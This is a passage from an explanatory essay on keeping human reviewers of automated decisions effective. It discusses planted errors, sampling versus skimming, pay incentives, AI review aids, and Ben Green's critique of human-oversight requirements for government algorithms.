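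Screeners therefore don't seem to catch planted weapons mainly by recognising fakes. A larger distortion is that the system often puts weapons in nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray, where they are easy to see. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the airport's 88% hit rate overstates how well screeners would detect real weapons. An office that planted only obvious errors would likewise overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

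### Whether planting improves detection

Planted errors may also help people notice real ones, because they make errors seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Scattering 50 extra displays with a T through the task, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the regular displays without increasing false alarms.

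Students who had to look for both T and O improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. Further experiments suggested that they improved because they changed their estimate of how common each letter was, not just because they got feedback. Planting wrong incomes in a benefit office might therefore help officials catch wrong incomes, but not cases where the software has merged two applicants' files. Checking a file is also much harder than finding a letter, so the size of the effect may be different.

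Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to read. In the hypothetical marketplace, reviewers stopped reading when fewer than 2% of rulings were wrong. If only 60 of 6,000 rulings are wrong, adding 62 wrong ones would bring the rate back to 2%. This works only if reviewers gain as much from catching a planted error as from catching a real one and can't tell them apart.

To plant errors, somebody has to forge convincing supporting documents and make sure that no planted refusal reaches an applicant if a reviewer approves it. Each planted case also takes up time that the reviewer could spend on a real one.

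### Reading some files or glancing at all of them

An office that can't hire more reviewers can choose how to use the time of those it has. Suppose the housing office drafts 1,200 refusals a week, of which 60 are wrong, and has 20 hours for review. It can give every draft one minute or give 240 of them five minutes each. Five minutes allows a full reading, which catches 90% of the errors in the drafts reviewed, while a one-minute glance catches 10% because most of the evidence is in attachments.

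| How the office uses 20 hours | Errors caught | Wrong refusals sent | Files nobody reads in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at all 1,200 drafts | 6 | 54 | 1,200 |
| A full reading of 240 chosen at random | 11 | 49 | 960 |
| A full reading of the 240 that software rates riskiest, if they contain half the errors | 27 | 33 | 960 |

The glance does better than the random sample only if it catches more than 18% of errors, which it could if the errors were visible in the draft itself, such as a missing date of birth.

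Full readings also help when software repeats a mistake. Suppose 20 of the 60 errors come from reading four-weekly pay as weekly pay. Reading a random sample in full has a 98% chance of exposing at least one of them. The office can then search for every applicant with four-weekly pay and correct all 20, which raises the expected number of corrected errors from 11 to about 27. Reviewers who only glance at the drafts would miss the pattern because each draft is internally consistent.

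Reviewing only the riskiest drafts is dangerous if the risk score misses the same problems as the software. If the 240 drafts contained just 10% of the errors, reviewers would catch five, fewer than with a random sample. Some random selection is therefore worth keeping, as in the smear rules, because it reveals errors that the risk score misses.

Sampling is a serious problem when the law or a contract promises everyone an individual review. In the table, 960 applicants get no human consideration. If one of them has an unusual circumstance that no rule anticipated, it will go unnoticed, and the office can't truthfully tell any of them that a person decided. Better average accuracy does little for an applicant whose file nobody opened. In Arizona, an insurer that reviewed only a sample of its medical refusals would break the law. Glancing at every file would also break the promise, though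 this would be easier to hide. To review every file properly, the housing office would need 100 hours a week, five times what it has.

### Pay, targets and written reasons

Extra time does little good if reviewers lose money or status by taking it. Donald York, who led California's association of smear technicians in the 1980s, said that people paid per slide could "convince ourselves that we are doing a good job". Ending payment per case removes that temptation.

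Abolishing speed bonuses may not be enough, however. Elsheikh's technicians had no mandatory quota, and the researchers stressed that the higher number was only an expectation. The technicians still set themselves quotas, and two used a timer. They said they thought less about patients and felt guilty about it. An employer who drops the bonuses but still sends everyone a monthly ranking, as Cigna did, could expect much the same behaviour.

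Rankings by refusal rate have a different fault, since they reward one answer whether or not it is right. A better measure would combine planted errors with drafts known to be sound:

score = share of planted errors caught − share of sound drafts wrongly rejected

An office can plant errors in some drafts and score each official by the share of planted errors caught minus the share of sound drafts rejected. An official who catches 47 of 50 errors and rejects 2 of 50 sound drafts scores 90%, while one who approves everything, rejects everything or guesses scores about zero. The score doesn't reward speed, but officials could still neglect kinds of error that the office never plants.

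Employers can also give reviewers credit for the time that a justified refusal takes, which Cigna's reported formula did not do. A colleague would have to re-check some of the reviewers' corrections to stop them from inventing faults.

Written reasons work best when reviewers must give them for approvals as well as refusals. In Utah, judges had to explain only refusals. A housing official could be asked to name one fact from the file that isn't in the draft, such as the date of the last payslip. Without opening the file, that is harder than pasting in a standard paragraph. But the case for these reforms rests mostly on inference from the cases and models, because hardly anyone has compared error rates before and after introducing them.

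### AI help for reviewers

AI can save some of the time that these remedies take. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, a newer digital system cut the time to review a smear from 138 seconds to 70, while agreement with the final diagnosis stayed about the same. A laboratory with a fixed number of technicians could use the saved time to examine difficult slides for longer, or it could give them twice as many slides. The earlier machines led to higher workload limits, and Elsheikh argues that faster screening cancels out the accuracy the machines add.

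A second AI can also check the first one's output before a person sees it. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes how the newspaper VG uses one model to suggest headlines and other details for about 200 articles a day. In October 2026 a second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms using the system. Journalists check the attempts that pass. Trattner's research centre receives money from VG's owner, and the article does not report how many of the rejections were correct.

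A second model that filters out errors also makes the remaining ones rarer, so it can weaken human review just as a more accurate first model can. If it removes 80 of 100 errors and the reviewer stops reading, 20 get through. Without the second model, 10 would get through if she caught 90%.

The main objection to AI help is that a reviewer may defer to the second machine as readily as to the first. Elsheikh's hurried technicians looked only at the areas the machine had selected. Elsheikh reports that in most missed cases the abnormality was visible in one of those areas, so people overlooked what the machine had shown them. But a machine can also direct attention away from the evidence. Colorado reportedly bars AI from assisting in reviews that applicants request.

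A tool probably helps an official more if it puts the payslip next to the income in the draft, so that she can compare them, than if it displays "verified", which is another answer for her to accept. Recording her own answer before she sees the system's would show when she changed it, although doctors who answered first were no better at resisting an AI's errors.

A reviewer who already knows the case may not need such a tool. At Bergens Tidende, another Norwegian newspaper, reporters check AI summaries of their own articles. An editor there told Trattner that this takes between a few seconds and two minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write a summary by hand. These estimates suggest that the minimum reading time depends on who is reading. A benefit office could send each draft to the caseworker who interviewed the applicant, if there was one.

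### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

These remedies all try to make human review work, but Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks governments should stop treating it as the main safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green's survey of 41 policies, argues that oversight requirements give false assurance because people mostly can't meet them, and that they let governments blame front-line staff for failures. Green doubts that training reviewers, or making them give their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, would reliably solve the problem. In 2025, the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* also quoted Green as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

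Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could use the system. The housing office would have to test its officials on drafts with known errors, at their real workload, before any applicant received a refusal. If the officials caught only one error in ten, the office could not present their approval as a safeguard.

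Such a test would expose many token reviews before they did any harm, but the result would hold only for the conditions tested. An office could pass with 50 drafts a day and double the load a year later, so it would have to repeat the test whenever the workload or the software changed. Agencies also have an incentive to design tests they will pass.

Defenders of individual review reply that a system with good average results can still treat individuals unjustly. Reuben Binns, whose work Green discusses, argues that individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, which requires human judgement because algorithms generalise from other cases. A system that is right 97% of the time misjudges 3% of people, and no test can identify them in advance.

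Kerry Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, published by Contestability, explains what makes an individual review useful. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve. The applicant has nothing to investigate if she learns only that the employer considered "employment information", but if she learns the actual reason, she can show that the record is wrong or that the employer misapplied the requirement. Thornhill also wants people to be protected from avoidable harm during the review, and the reviewer to have the power to change the result.

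A reviewer who hears an appeal has an advantage over an official with a queue of drafts, because the applicant has pointed to the possible mistake. Green's evidence is weaker against this kind of review than against routine sign-offs. Legal duties to involve a person also give people something to enforce. The patients suing Cigna rely on a promise that a medical director would decide, and without it they would have found it harder to challenge how the company used its software.

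The two positions are compatible if an institution has to test its system first and then offer a full review to anyone who objects. People who don't object would still depend on the quality of the tests.
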